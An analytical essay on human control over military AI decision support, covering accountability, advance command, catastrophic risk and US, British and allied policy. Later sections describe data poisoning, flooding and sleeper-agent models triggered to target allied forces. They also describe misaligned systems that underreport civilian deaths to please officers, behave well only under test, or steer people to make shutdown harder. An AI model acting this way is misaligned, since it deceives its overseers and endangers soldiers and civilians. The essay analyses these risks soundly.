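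Tracing requires more than a signature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that someone who cannot appreciate a system's real capabilities may lack meaningful control even if her own action causes the result. In the farmhouse case, the sergeant caused the strike but knew nothing about the radio. An engineer knew that the software heavily weighted the timing of transmissions, but not that ambulance crews in this region use radios. The battalion commander ordered his squads to comply and knew only that the system had passed its tests. If the engineer's warning had reached him and he had accepted the risk, the strike would trace back to him. If nobody connected these facts, it might trace back to whoever had a duty to connect them, though it may be hard to show who that was.

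Neither condition requires the sergeant herself to understand the strike, which fits the theory's purpose. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes that purpose as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. One responsible person anywhere in the chain can close such a gap, but the ambulance volunteers also needed someone who could stop the rocket.

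### What the human is there to do

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue that a human must always do three jobs for control to count as meaningful.

The human has to act as a fail-safe, preventing the machine's failures from harming civilians. Testers have made image-recognition software mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A machine could make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average and still make some that any soldier would notice. The human also has to be what Amoroso and Tamburrini call an "accountability attractor", a person who meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the attack is a crime. Finally, the human has to act as a moral agent, so that a machine does not make decisions about people's lives, bodies or property in a war.

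The sergeant was well placed to be the fail-safe, because a man in her own squad had seen the stretchers, but the display left out the one fact that would have shown her why they mattered. She attracts accountability in the everyday sense, because her name is in the log. But a court would have to ask what she knew and intended, and she honestly believed she was firing at an observer. As for moral agency, the battalion commander decided that his troops may attack enemy observers and the sergeant decided to follow the display, but nobody decided that the people in this house should die.

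The role of moral agent also applies to orders that risk the lives of the soldiers who receive them, which people debating weapons tend to miss. The earlier order to occupy the mill was not an attack, so a rule about individual attacks does not cover it. Yet if the system keeps the squad there under shellfire so that another squad can cross the river, it has made a decision about the lives of the soldiers in the mill. Amoroso and Tamburrini were writing about the people whom weapons strike, but they explicitly include combatants among those whose lives a machine should not decide about, and their reason seems to apply just as well to soldiers who take its orders. Sparrow and Henschke are uneasy about machines that send people to their deaths for the same reason.

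### The extension to advice

Amoroso and Tamburrini later returned to the subject with Diego Mauri, this time to ask what control means when the machine only advises. Amoroso and colleagues begin with a standard that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021. People must be able to assess whether the weapon is limited to legitimate military targets, and to intervene if it is not. With decision support, they argue, the main danger is that the software distorts what people believe. People therefore need to be able to do four things:

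- assess whether the system's inferences are true
- form a considered and well-informed judgment of its recommendations
- foresee the likely effects of acting on them
- filter its information and advice.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a human fail-safe is needed even when a human always makes the final decision, because time pressure, too much information and pressure from superiors can leave only a "procedural façade of control". They think this happened in the reported targeting practice in Gaza.

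The sergeant's 90 seconds and one-line label are such a façade, but someone else in the battalion might have control. Suppose a captain at headquarters reviews every strike before the task reaches a squad. He has twenty minutes, can open the radio log and the drone footage, and regularly rejects targets.

| Ability | What it takes at the farmhouse | The sergeant | The captain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the inference | Finding out why the system thinks an observer is inside | No, she sees only a label and a percentage | Yes, he can examine the log and the footage |
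| Judge the recommendation | Asking whether a smoke screen would do instead of a rocket | Barely, because she has 90 seconds | Yes |
| Foresee the effects | Knowing who is in and around the house | Partly, because she can see the yard | Partly, because he has a blast estimate but an older picture |
| Filter the advice | Setting the label aside or refusing the task | Only if the lieutenant grants an exception | Yes |

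In this version the army has a fair amount of control over the strike, but the soldier who fires has almost none. Gun crews have likewise long fired at coordinates they could not check, and a rule requiring all four abilities of everyone who fires would forbid much of ordinary warfare. It would be unreasonable to ask more of the sergeant than of a gun crew just because a computer sent the task.

However, the captain could study the log for twenty minutes and still approve the strike, because he does not know about the stretchers. A superior's control works better if what the operator knows can reach that superior. An extra line on the display, such as "radio active during shelling", might have prompted the corporal to speak. A button that held the task and sent his report to the captain would have given the report some effect. A reasonable standard for directed operators might therefore be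 that someone with all four abilities has decided on this particular attack, and that the person carrying it out knows the main reason for it and can halt it without penalty.

Both parts of this standard are easy to lose. If the captain has to review 400 strikes a day, he cannot spend twenty minutes on each. If he approves a whole category, such as every transmitter near the front line, he has not considered the farmhouse at all. There would be no meaningful control at either level, even though the organisation chart would look the same.

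### Setting the limits beforehand

Some researchers propose asking for meaningful human command instead of control. People would decide in advance what a system should achieve and what it may do, and then let it act.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders would authorise a system's future actions before an operation. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records what doctors should do if she can no longer decide for herself. Commanders would prepare by working with the system in training and simulation. There, a cyber defence that normally reacts faster than anyone can follow would run slowly enough for people to examine each decision, and an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks would run quickly enough to hold their attention. The chapter sets no legal or ethical limits for particular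 systems, and leaves open whether their behaviour is predictable enough to authorise in advance.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) base *Meaningful Human Command* on mission command, which leaves the method to subordinates. They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems, depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and does not match how armies assign responsibility. They illustrate their alternative with a fictional story about a wounded soldier.

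Enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle's console offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly under trees. The vehicle's orders are to put concealment before speed, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if a route change adds more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

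A good human driver would probably have done the same, but the commander approved the detour only after the vehicle had acted, and Hepworth and colleagues call it "originally unapproved". When the vehicle lost contact, it gave itself more freedom even though nobody could correct it. This is a sensible rule when delay may kill a patient, but for a system that assigns targets, it might be safer to hold fire until contact returns. The commander would have to choose between such rules beforehand, and so would need to anticipate events like the fallen tree or the ambulance radio.

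Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a similar idea, a Dutch proposal that treats control at the planning stage as sufficient. They think it can work for fixed targets that planners know about in advance. It helps little with targets that appear during an operation, and conditions can change after people have given their approval. Simulation reduces this problem only for situations that somebody thought to simulate.

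The proposal is most convincing in the evacuation story, where the machine is also the subordinate and the team is a centaur. When software directs soldiers, the battalion commander tells the system that he wants the bridge before dark, and the system decides who goes to the mill. The system then has the freedom that mission command used to give the sergeant, while she receives detailed tasks. Hepworth and colleagues say their framework extends to all military AI, but it would protect her judgment only if she also received the commander's intent and could depart from a task that no longer served it.

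Meaningful human command mostly moves the problem up to the commander. The commander in the story chose from three routes that the vehicle proposed based on its own estimates of time, exposure and breakdown risk. That choice was meaningful only if the commander could assess those estimates, foresee the consequences and ask for a fourth route. Amoroso and colleagues require the same abilities of anyone who uses machine advice. Still, choosing at an earlier, calmer moment makes these abilities easier to exercise, which is a real gain when a missile leaves only seconds to respond.

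Hepworth and colleagues also argue that there is no accountability gap, because people always make a chain of decisions before a system goes into use. But this does not guarantee that anyone in the chain is to blame. By Devitt's own conditions, people are not morally responsible for results they could not have foreseen or for decisions that others forced on them. After the farmhouse strike, the battalion commander might say that the result was unforeseeable, and the sergeant might say that the decision was forced, although an order to comply is weaker than outright coercion.

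### Is the concept too vague, too strict or too crude?

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noted that people who call for meaningful human control often do not specify whether humans should control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. When a system directs its operator, the things to control could also include the list of options, the order of tasks and what appears on the map. Article 36 (2016) replied to this kind of criticism that it had always offered the concept as an approach for structuring debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider its "constructive ambiguity" a strength because it gives governments that disagree a common subject. Hepworth and colleagues report that the Geneva talks have since adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is not much more precise.

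A programmer deciding what the sergeant's display shows needs a definite requirement, even if ambiguity may help a diplomat. The four abilities meet this need better because armies could test them. Researchers could give fifty sergeants a display with some wrong labels and record how many could find the basis for a label and how many stopped the task.

Others suspect that meaningful human control is a ban on autonomous weapons under another name. The think tank CNAS (2015) traced the phrase to supporters of such a ban. Human Rights Watch, in a passage which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, wrote that a ban amounts to a requirement of meaningful human control. A version that permitted no autonomy would outlaw defences that few people object to, such as the Phalanx gun on ships and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets.

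Amoroso and Tamburrini answer by varying the requirement. They use a scale with five levels of human control:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets, and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a human can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

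The top two levels would be the default for every weapon. Governments could agree on exceptions, such as allowing the fourth level for defences that shoot only at incoming objects. The fifth level would not count as meaningful control. An armed force can accept such limits without giving up the weapon. Britain's Brimstone missile could at first only search for targets by itself. The Royal Air Force found that this did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so it had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

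A deeper version of the objection is that people cannot meet the standard even if armies try. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog gives three reasons: the limits of human thinking when people work with computers, the basis on which algorithms reach decisions, and the short time in which the systems act. If this is true of a particular use, it is a reason to avoid that use rather than a fault in the standard, though governments that badly want the system may prefer to weaken the standard. These limits are less severe in some uses than in others. A planner choosing a supply route for next week has time to check it and can often correct a mistake.

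The five-level scale also shows why this debate needs a more detailed list of human roles. The brigade commander who chose among three plans without seeing a fourth would be at the second level if the plans were targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat that level as one of the safest. The sergeant and the captain with his twenty minutes would be at the third. The scale records who chooses and who approves, but not what they know, and it has no level for a person who carries out a task that somebody else approved.

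A more detailed list for the farmhouse strike would separate the people who set the goal, chose the confidence threshold, checked the evidence, ordered squads to comply and fired the rocket. Each needs different information and a different power to intervene. But five people can blame one another more easily than two can, so Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to define each person's responsibility explicitly, from design to operations. The sergeant could be responsible only for stopping the task if she or her squad knows something that undermines the reason for it, but she can be held to that only if the display shows her the reason.

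## How the loss of control could become a catastrophe

The battalion in the farmhouse example made a terrible mistake, but its commander did not necessarily lose control. If the squad reports that evening what it found in the house, and engineers correct the rule about radios, he can still direct his troops. He loses control if the strikes continue because nobody notices that something is wrong, nobody can find the fault, or the battalion can no longer fight without the software. Even that would be a local disaster, and would become a catastrophe only if the fault reached many units, or weapons that can kill very large numbers of people, before anyone stopped it.

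### What people lose when they lose control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, criticize warnings about losing control of AI for not explaining what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a person does not control the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, or a lottery they win once, because they cannot win it reliably.

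Their definition has four requirements. They apply as follows to a battalion commander who wants to take a bridge before dark.

| Requirement | What the commander needs | How he could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | He can choose the bridge and later change his mind | Only the software can draft a new plan in time |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening | Reports reach him, and his orders change what squads do | The map omits the mill, or his order to halt arrives after the attack |
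| Enough variety of response | He can deal with whatever disturbs the plan | Sixty squads ask for exceptions at once |
| Aligned goals | Squads, artillery and software work towards the same result | The software maximises completed tasks, while he wants few deaths |

In Chin and colleagues' account, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. If the planning software crashes halfway through a river crossing and nobody has a copy of the plan, nobody is in control of the battalion. They therefore think that AI far below superhuman ability can cause a loss of control. They also stress the need to specify who has lost control and at what level. A lieutenant may have no say in what her platoon does while the general above her still directs the campaign.

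The definition is so broad that it covers a commander whom a stronger enemy keeps from reaching the bridge, though few people would call that a loss of control over AI. The narrower meaning fits the military problem better. In that sense, control is lost when the responsible people can no longer steer, correct or stop what a system brings about. The four requirements are still useful for finding out what went wrong.

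An armed force can gradually lose control by depending on an AI system, even one that does what people ask. Suppose a division replaces a third of its planning staff each year, and the newcomers plan only with software. After three years, about 30 percent of the staff will have planned an attack without it, and after five years, about 13 percent. The commander can still switch the software off, but each year the staff would be less able to plan without it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this deskilling. How quickly it happens in a real headquarters is unclear, and regular exercises without the software would slow it.

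Operators can also lose control because a system pursues aims they did not set, and this can happen on the first day, while everyone still has the old skills. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, developers accidentally reward a system for a slightly wrong objective, and it learns to favour targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter. A commander who discovers this can turn the system off only if his staff can take over its work, so dependence makes a wrong aim harder to correct even though it does not cause one.

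### How bad a catastrophe would be

Turchin and Denkenberger's classification of AI risks covers only outcomes that cause human extinction or end civilisation. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) sets a lower threshold of at least one million deaths across several regions, over a period of minutes to several years. Even an error as deadly as the strike on the school in Minab would fall far short of both thresholds.

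Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons could kill a million people in the near term, given what they cost and how many countries can produce of them. They are more worried about AI combined with nuclear weapons. They cite an estimate that the American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. They also cite research suggesting that smoke from 100 nuclear bombs on cities could damage farming enough to put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, although other scientists dispute the models.

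AI can make the use of nuclear weapons more likely without controlling them. Maas and colleagues point to systems at the edge of nuclear command, such as electrical grids and the computers that supply intelligence. Software that directs ordinary soldiers is even further from nuclear command, but it could draw two nuclear-armed countries into a war, or make a war between them worse.

### An ordinary error in many units

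Suppose an army sends 300 squads a software update on the same morning, and the update contains the rule that a radio indicates enemy soldiers. Its engineers tested the rule in a region where only soldiers used radios. By evening, the software has ordered twenty squads to fire on houses with civilian radios. An intelligence officer who made the same mistake might have picked out one or two houses before a colleague corrected him, but the software applies the rule wherever it finds a similar radio.

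Each sergeant has good reasons to comply. The system has usually been right, her orders are to carry out its tasks, and she sees only one house. If she finds stretchers in the ruins, she will probably assume it was a single bad strike. Only someone who compares reports from all twenty squads could see the pattern, and even they would see twenty successes if the software records each destroyed house as an enemy observer killed.

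The number of deaths then depends on how long it takes to trace the fault. At twenty strikes a day, an army that takes a day to find it hits 20 houses, and one that takes a week hits 140. Tracing may be slow. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), military AI draws on commercial satellites, open sources, contractors and allies, and it can be extremely difficult to tell which one introduced an error. The army must also be able to withdraw the update without cutting off the information its squads rely on.

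The evidence for this danger is better than for a hijacked or misaligned system, because something like it has reportedly happened. Lavender reportedly applied one error-prone scoring method to almost everyone in Gaza. But the officers' superiors knew about the errors when they approved Lavender, so they had accepted the errors rather than lost control of the system.

Turchin and Denkenberger fear a wrong command that spreads across a whole military. Soldiers would carry out such a command more slowly than robots, and some of them would look at what they were shooting at. Such an error would therefore probably end in a massacre or a defeat. It would have to affect nuclear forces or provoke a nuclear-armed country to kill a million people.

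### An enemy who issues the instructions

An attacker could cause the same damage on purpose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe three ways to turn a decision-support system against its users. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the model's training data so that it learns subtly wrong behaviour. An attacker can also feed the system false sensor data during an operation. Finally, an attacker can use a "sleeper agent", a model altered to behave normally in tests but work against its operators when a particular trigger appears. It might then select allied forces as targets.

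The Federation of American Scientists adds flooding, in which an enemy overwhelms the system with misleading data so that important signals drop down the list. The enemy doesn't need to break into the system to do this. If it learned about the rule on radios, it could leave 200 cheap transmitters in empty houses, and the squads could spend a day attacking those houses.

A sleeper agent would be more dangerous. Suppose the trigger is the battalion's arrival at the river. The displays then send two squads to a ford that the enemy has mined, and direct the artillery to fire on the mill where a third squad is waiting. The codes that armies use to detect forged orders would not help, because these tasks come from the authorised system over the proper network. Soldiers who obeyed the battalion commander's standing instruction to follow the displays would be helping the enemy.

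A gun crew could stop the attack on the mill by radioing the squad there, so a competent attacker would jam the radios at the same moment. The Federation of American Scientists warns that operators may rely more on automated functions when jamming degrades systems. They should rely on those functions less if an enemy has tampered with the software. Constant suspicion also has risks, because officers who expect false instructions may ignore a true warning. An enemy could therefore gain from just a rumour that it had poisoned the system.

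Researchers have observed these kinds of failure in experiments with frontier models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Hidden behaviour can apparently survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke it. This is good evidence of what an attacker with access to a model could do, but it doesn't show much about how hard it is to get access to a military one. False inputs are a more immediate problem, since forces in Ukraine already try to exploit each other's autonomous systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists. There is no publicly known case of an enemy directing troops through the troops' own planning software.

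The attacker could also be a third country that wants two others to fight. Maas and colleagues use the term "catalytic escalation" for cases where a third party's interference with nuclear command systems sets off a nuclear war. Interference with software that directs conventional forces could lead to war in a similar way if it caused an attack that the victim blamed on the other government.

### Two forces that both follow machine advice

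Two armies can drive each other towards war even if neither system malfunctions. Suppose countries A and B each have a system that recommends how to respond to the other's troop movements. Each recommends a response 20 percent larger than the other side's last move, because it seems safer to be slightly stronger. After ten moves, the response is about six times as large as the move that started the exchange:

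1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

If each system recommended a response 20 percent smaller, the tenth would be about a tenth as large as the first move (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If the responses grow instead, an officer who approves a single recommendation sees a modest increase and has no information showing where the series is heading. The speed of the moves determines whether somebody else can notice in time. Diplomats have ten days to intervene if the systems make one move a day, but only ten hours if they make one an hour.

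*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an extreme version, which it calls a flash war. It compares this with the stock market crash of 2010, when automated trading programs amplified ordinary price movements until about a trillion dollars of value vanished within minutes. The market soon recovered, but a war would be harder to reverse. Turchin and Denkenberger used the same comparison in 2018 for two military AIs that attack each other with stronger and stronger cyberweapons.

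The comparison fits automatic retaliation best. Hendrycks and colleagues mention MonsterMind, a system for blocking cyberattacks that, according to a 2014 leak, the U.S. National Security Agency was developing. It might later have struck back without human involvement. If a person has to approve every move, escalation can go no faster than the approvals, but this protection weakens as approvals get quicker.

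People may approve the moves because waiting also seems dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists expects leaders to fear losing the advantage of striking first, and to worry that the enemy will read a pause to check as weakness. Maas and colleagues add that a government might rush because it believes the other side has a very fast system, even if that system does not exist.

A conventional attack can also look like the start of a nuclear one. Suppose A's planning system recommends bombing a radar because it guides B's air defences. B also uses the radar to watch for nuclear missiles, and concludes that A wants to blind it before a nuclear strike. The officer who approved the attack may not have known about this second use, since her screen may have shown only the word "radar". A's leaders may be afraid that an apology would make them look weak, and even if they offer one, it may not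 convince B that no nuclear strike is coming.

To stop the exchange, somebody has to look at the whole of it and be willing to do less than the system advises. Individuals have done this before, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a computer warning of American missiles was false.

Wargames provide some evidence about what these systems would recommend. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which frontier language models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises when time was short. They suggest that a decision-support system could have a similar bias if it optimised for tactical success and gave too little weight to political consequences.

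Such simulations give good reason to distrust a model's advice in a crisis, but they do not show what a government would do with that advice. People can tone it down, as the student strategists did with Donovan's first recommendation. A more useful wargame would compare teams of people, teams of models, and people who receive a model's advice, with both sides set up the same way. Even then, nobody could check the results against reality because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, there are few if any real cases of AI-supported decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear crises.

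### A misaligned system that acts through people

A system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its operators intend. Developers train AI on measurable stand-ins for what they want. Suppose they reward a planning system whenever officers accept its plans. The system could learn that officers reject plans with high estimates of civilian deaths, and start to produce lower estimates. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this as sycophancy, or telling operators what they want to hear. This can happen even if the system is not hostile to anyone, and the officers comply because the plans look humane.

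A more capable system might learn that it scores better when nobody changes its settings. The Federation of American Scientists warns that such a system could also learn to recognise tests and behave well during them. The Federation compares the danger to that of a disloyal employee who has valid credentials and knows how the organisation works.

Software in this position could act through people and would not need robots. It could have a technician approve a routine access request, a supply officer send spare generators to a data centre, and a squad guard the building. Each task would have a plausible reason. None of these people would know that together they were making the system harder to switch off, and they would have learned not to ask because the army had got used to small tasks without explanations.

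Turchin and Denkenberger give a reason to expect an AI to cooperate with its owners at first instead of openly revolting. An AI that turned against its owners early would have to escape from them while improving itself, and it would have more enemies. One that worked with its owners would have their help, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect military projects with cooperative AIs to get ahead. The AI could still turn against its builders later. Turchin and Denkenberger also suggest that a confined AI might invent a danger and demand to be released to prevent it. In a headquarters, the equivalent might be a false warning that the enemy will attack at dawn unless officers stop reviewing individual tasks.

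This argument assumes far more than the sycophantic planner scenario does, because it requires a system that makes long-term plans and seeks power. Experiments provide evidence of the simpler faults, but no AI system is known to have secretly used an armed force for its own ends.

AI systems can at least try to get people to act for them. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in a test had put pressure on a real software maintainer, someone who looks after a program that other people use. This small incident does not establish that the agents had any lasting aim. They were stopped because the maintainer was free to refuse and did so, and a soldier under a standing order to comply has less freedom to refuse.

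How seriously people take this danger depends on what they expect of AI. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes those who regard it as a powerful but normal technology from those who think it may become an autonomous power. Errors that spread, enemy tampering and escalation are dangerous on either view, but a system that recruits people for its own purposes mainly worries those who expect AI to become much more autonomous.

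### Four levels of command and one picture

In all these cases, somebody in the chain of command could refuse. Safety engineers compare such protections to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in them. An accident happens only when the holes line up. A simple calculation shows why this can happen when people in the chain rely on the same machine-generated picture of the situation.

Suppose a bad order has to pass through four levels of command, and the people at each level refuse it with a probability of 0.3. If they decide independently, the order gets through all four with a probability of

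0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

Now suppose all four levels rely on the same machine-generated picture of the situation, so they either all refuse or all comply. The order then passes with a probability of 0.7, as if there were only one level.

| Arrangement | Probability that the bad order passes |
|---|---|
| Four levels that decide independently | 0.24 |
| Ten levels that decide independently | 0.03 |
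| Four levels that share one picture | 0.70 |
| Ten levels that share one picture | 0.70 |
| Three levels that share one picture, and a fourth with its own view | 0.49 |

In this model, adding people who look at the same screen does not lower the probability, but a single sergeant who can see the street herself lowers it from 0.70 to 0.49. An army that wants more protection should therefore look for separate sources of information before it requires more people to sign off.

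The figure of 0.3 is invented, and obedience experiments cannot provide a real one. The calculation also assumes that every level is equally likely to refuse and that one refusal stops the order permanently. In practice, a superior may overrule or replace the person who refused, which would raise all the calculated probabilities that the order is carried out.

Real chains of command probably fall between the two extremes, because people can look at the same information and disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an example from a Soviet submarine during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. American warships were dropping depth charges near it, and its crew had no radio contact and did not know whether a war had started. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, who happened to be on board, knew no more than they did but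 talked the captain out of it. If people with the same information decide together half of the time and independently the other half, the bad order has a 0.47 probability of passing.

Independent checks also stop some good orders. If each of four independent levels wrongly refuses one good order in ten, only about 66 percent of good orders get through, compared with 90 percent when everyone decides together. So armies have sound reasons to want a shared picture of the situation. The right balance depends on how much harm a bad order could do, which ranges from some wasted fuel for a wrong supply route to millions of deaths for a wrong attack on a nuclear power.

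Independent levels work best when bad orders are rare. If a system issues ten separate bad orders, and each must pass four independent levels, the chance that at least one gets through is about 94 percent.

### Why armed forces might accept the danger

Military leaders may understand these dangers and still give machines more power. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a leader who believes that more autonomous weapons carry a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The leader may accept the 10 percent risk, even if losing control could mean human extinction.

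The paper's example uses deliberately stark numbers. Few governments face almost certain defeat unless they adopt one technology, and leaders who fear an enemy tend to exaggerate the danger of holding back. But the example shows how the risk adds up across countries. If five rivals each accept an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of them loses control is about 41 percent. Every country bears that risk, including those that did not adopt the technology.

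Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which officials first ask AI systems for plans and find them better than their own. New weapons then leave less time to respond to an attack, so the officials reluctantly let the systems retaliate. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their rivals to hold back. Finally, one system wrongly detects an attack and retaliates, and the resulting war ends before anyone understands how it began.

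The story moves straight from advice to automatic retaliation. Between those stages, a minotaur army, in which people carry out what machines choose, could exist for a long time. It would be slower than the army in the story, and more people could refuse to act, but its leaders would have the same reason not to slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former U.S. Navy secretary, who observed that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Strengthening an army may deter an enemy, but it would not prevent an accident caused by a faulty update.

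### Reasons to doubt the worst outcomes

Each route to catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in a row: a fault occurs, testers miss it, people comply, nobody corrects it in time, and the damage spreads to nuclear weapons or something equally destructive. If each step had a one-in-five chance of happening, all five would happen in about one in 3,000 cases.

That calculation wrongly treats the steps as unrelated. A government that hurries a system into service because of a rival may also test it less, train people to comply and shorten reviews. If the first step still had a probability of one in five but each later step had a probability of one half, the result would be about one in 80. Both figures are invented, but the gap between them shows that a long list of conditions is less reassuring when the conditions have a common cause. Turchin and Denkenberger note that real accidents usually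 combine failures at several levels, from missing regulation to mistakes by managers, programmers and operators.

Armed forces also have many checks, including lawyers, rules of engagement, separate communications and several people who must agree before anyone uses the most dangerous weapons. These checks have worked in the past, sometimes narrowly. But Maas and colleagues point out that adding safety devices can make a system more complicated and harder to understand, which occasionally increases the danger. The checks are also less effective if the lawyer, the commander and the crew all use the same software.

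The simplest reason for doubt is that nobody has documented an AI system running a chain of command. The reported use of Lavender comes closest, but people could have stopped using it. In 2023, Maas and colleagues wrote that few states seemed interested in automating nuclear command, and they expected cost, culture and technical problems to slow the military adoption of AI. That expectation has proved less accurate for decision support, as Maven has spread widely, but widespread use is still very different from machine command.

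Outsiders might not know if an army had gone further. The Federation of American Scientists notes that claims of human control are hard to verify, and that even some decision-makers inside a government may not see how people actually use its systems. So the lack of a documented case is good evidence that machine command is not common and obvious, but weaker evidence that no unit has come close to it.

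Machine advice could also make a catastrophe less likely. If the crew of the *Vincennes* had trusted their combat system, they would have spared the airliner. In the example of the two countries, a planning system that showed the officer the radar's nuclear role might prevent a war that a tired human staff would have started by overlooking that role.

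## Law, responsibility and measures to keep people in command

The rules that a planning system's buyers and developers must follow help determine whether it warns an officer that a radar is also used to detect nuclear missiles. The best-known rules on military AI are about autonomous weapons, and some of them do not cover software that only advises.

### The gap in American policy

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before full development and again before troops receive it, with exceptions such as supervised defences against incoming missiles.

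The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a program that ranks targets at a headquarters but fires nothing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think such programs have escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume that advice leaves human judgment intact.

The directive does cover software that points out possible targets when it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, such as an armoured vehicle's gun that engages only targets an operator has selected. It probably does not cover the same software running on a headquarters computer that sends its results to the gun's crew, although a mistake could kill the same people.

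The farmhouse strike shows another weakness in the directive, which has no test for telling real control over target selection from formal control. The rocket launcher unlocked only when the sergeant pressed "confirm", so formally she selected the target. The launcher would then count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. A lawyer could object that the definition requires the operator to keep control over the selection, and that a sergeant with orders to comply has not really done so.

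President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which could include advisory software. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

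The doctrine for choosing targets bears more directly on decision support, but it is not public. Bloomberg reviewed a version from April 2026, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Humans currently initiate actions, but the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but provides none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be true today because the passage on AI initiating actions is about future systems.

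Congress may extend the directive's language to advice from AI. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it. It does not describe what that judgment would involve, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on a target could claim to have used it.

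### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's policy, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), covers more. Its foreword mentions decision support as a way to make planning faster and more rigorous. *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, confirms that the policy applies to digital systems as well as robots.

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares the wording that allies use.

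| Policy | Wording on the human role | Does it reach software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Not if the software is separate from a weapon |
| Britain, JSP 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | Yes |
| NATO, Principles of Responsible Use (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Apparently, since they concern AI in defence generally |

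All three rely on the word "appropriate", which leaves the details to training and procedure. The same law of war applies under each. Soldiers may attack only military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians.

The differences matter in practice when allies share software. The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a target from a partner's system at 02:47, with a confidence score of 0.94 and 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The commander asks a military lawyer, who has 30 of those seconds to advise, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia's own AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use and proportionate controls, but the article finds no published standard for this situation.

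Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review new weapons and new "means or methods" of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether decision support counts. If it does, they must also decide whether a new model inside the same software needs a new review. Maven's change from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, for example, could alter its advice while leaving its screens the same. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want such reviews to be mandatory, and The Cove proposes repeating them when a developer updates, retrains or replaces the model.

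### The Pentagon's strategy and the Anthropic dispute

The American strategy in 2026 is to adopt AI quickly and from several suppliers. The White House memorandum orders agencies to remove barriers to deployment, but it also requires systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor their operation and results and correct them. A battalion commander who never learns about the mill could not do this. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum holds commanders at every level personally accountable. However, the obligations in that passage concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, and do not specifically include checking a machine's targets.

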